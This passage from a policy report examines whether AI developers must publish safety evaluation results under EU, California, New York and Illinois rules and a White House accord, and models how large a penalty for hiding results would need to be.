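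Developers can also influence a ranking through the design of the tests, and running every test and publishing every score would not remove that influence. On December 1, Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft also wrote a classification of risks that Artificial Analysis now uses in its safety index, which compares open and closed models. The article does not name Gray Swan among the contributors to Nvidia's tools, so it is unclear whether the tools include the 12 joint tests. Because Nvidia releases open models, it has an interest in which risks the index measures.

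### What current rules require

Governments can require developers to report more or submit to outside checks, but the main rules cover only part of what readers would need to know.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct requirement for outside testing. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". NPR reported in September 2026 that the AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Both accounts can be correct if the requirement applies only to companies that have signed the code.

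Other duties produce reports that the public may never see. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to submit quarterly summaries of these assessments. The EU code requires a developer's model report to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it. Neither rule specifies what information about internal use should be disclosed or made public. The paper describes the internal-use reports under both rules, and under New York's RAISE Act, as nonpublic reports to regulators. The New York law was not yet in effect in December 2026; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 summary.

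California's law and the EU's AI Act leave a similar gap. They require companies to disclose safety risks, but a company can do so without publishing every test it ran to measure them.

Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with these requirements. The audit need not include new tests of a model or a search for unpublished results. If a company commits to little in its framework, as many do now, it can pass the audit without showing outsiders much. NPR said in September that no law mandated third-party evaluations, which is consistent with the bill if NPR meant tests of the models themselves.

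The White House accord, also from September 2026, is voluntary. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's account does not mention a promise to publish what the auditor finds.

As described in these sources, none of the rules requires a developer to say how many tests it ran or to publish every result. The rules may give regulators more accurate beliefs but help other readers little. No study seems to have measured either group's beliefs before and after such a rule took effect.

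### Penalties for leaving results out

A duty to publish has little effect if developers can break it without consequences. A penalty makes silence less attractive, and the earlier model, in which a developer may or may not have run a test, can be used to work out how large the penalty needs to be.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of developers have run the test, and readers know this. A developer that hides a result risks a fine, measured on the same scale as its reputation. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

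| Expected penalty | Developers hide results below | Readers' correct estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

As the penalty rises, silence becomes less suspicious, because more of the silent developers have no result to report. A developer with a terrible score then gains more by hiding it, so the penalty has to reach 0.5 before every developer discloses. If only one hidden result in ten is discovered, the fine would have to be 5, or ten times what the worst developer gains by staying silent. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators could make discovery more likely, which would allow a much smaller fine.

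Developers can be penalized without being fined. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, so a developer that refuses an audit could lose contracts. Public criticism can also act as a penalty, and it may have been why xAI eventually published a model card for Grok 4.

The main weakness of a penalty for hiding results is that a developer can avoid it by not running the test. A developer that fears a bad result on a dangerous-capability test would have a new reason not to run it. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to run the test and publish the result, but a developer could still comply while making only a weak effort to draw out the model's abilities.

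If a penalty made every developer with a result disclose it, readers who draw no conclusion from silence would be right in this model. They would put a silent developer at 0.50, the true average for silent developers, without having to learn about selective reporting.
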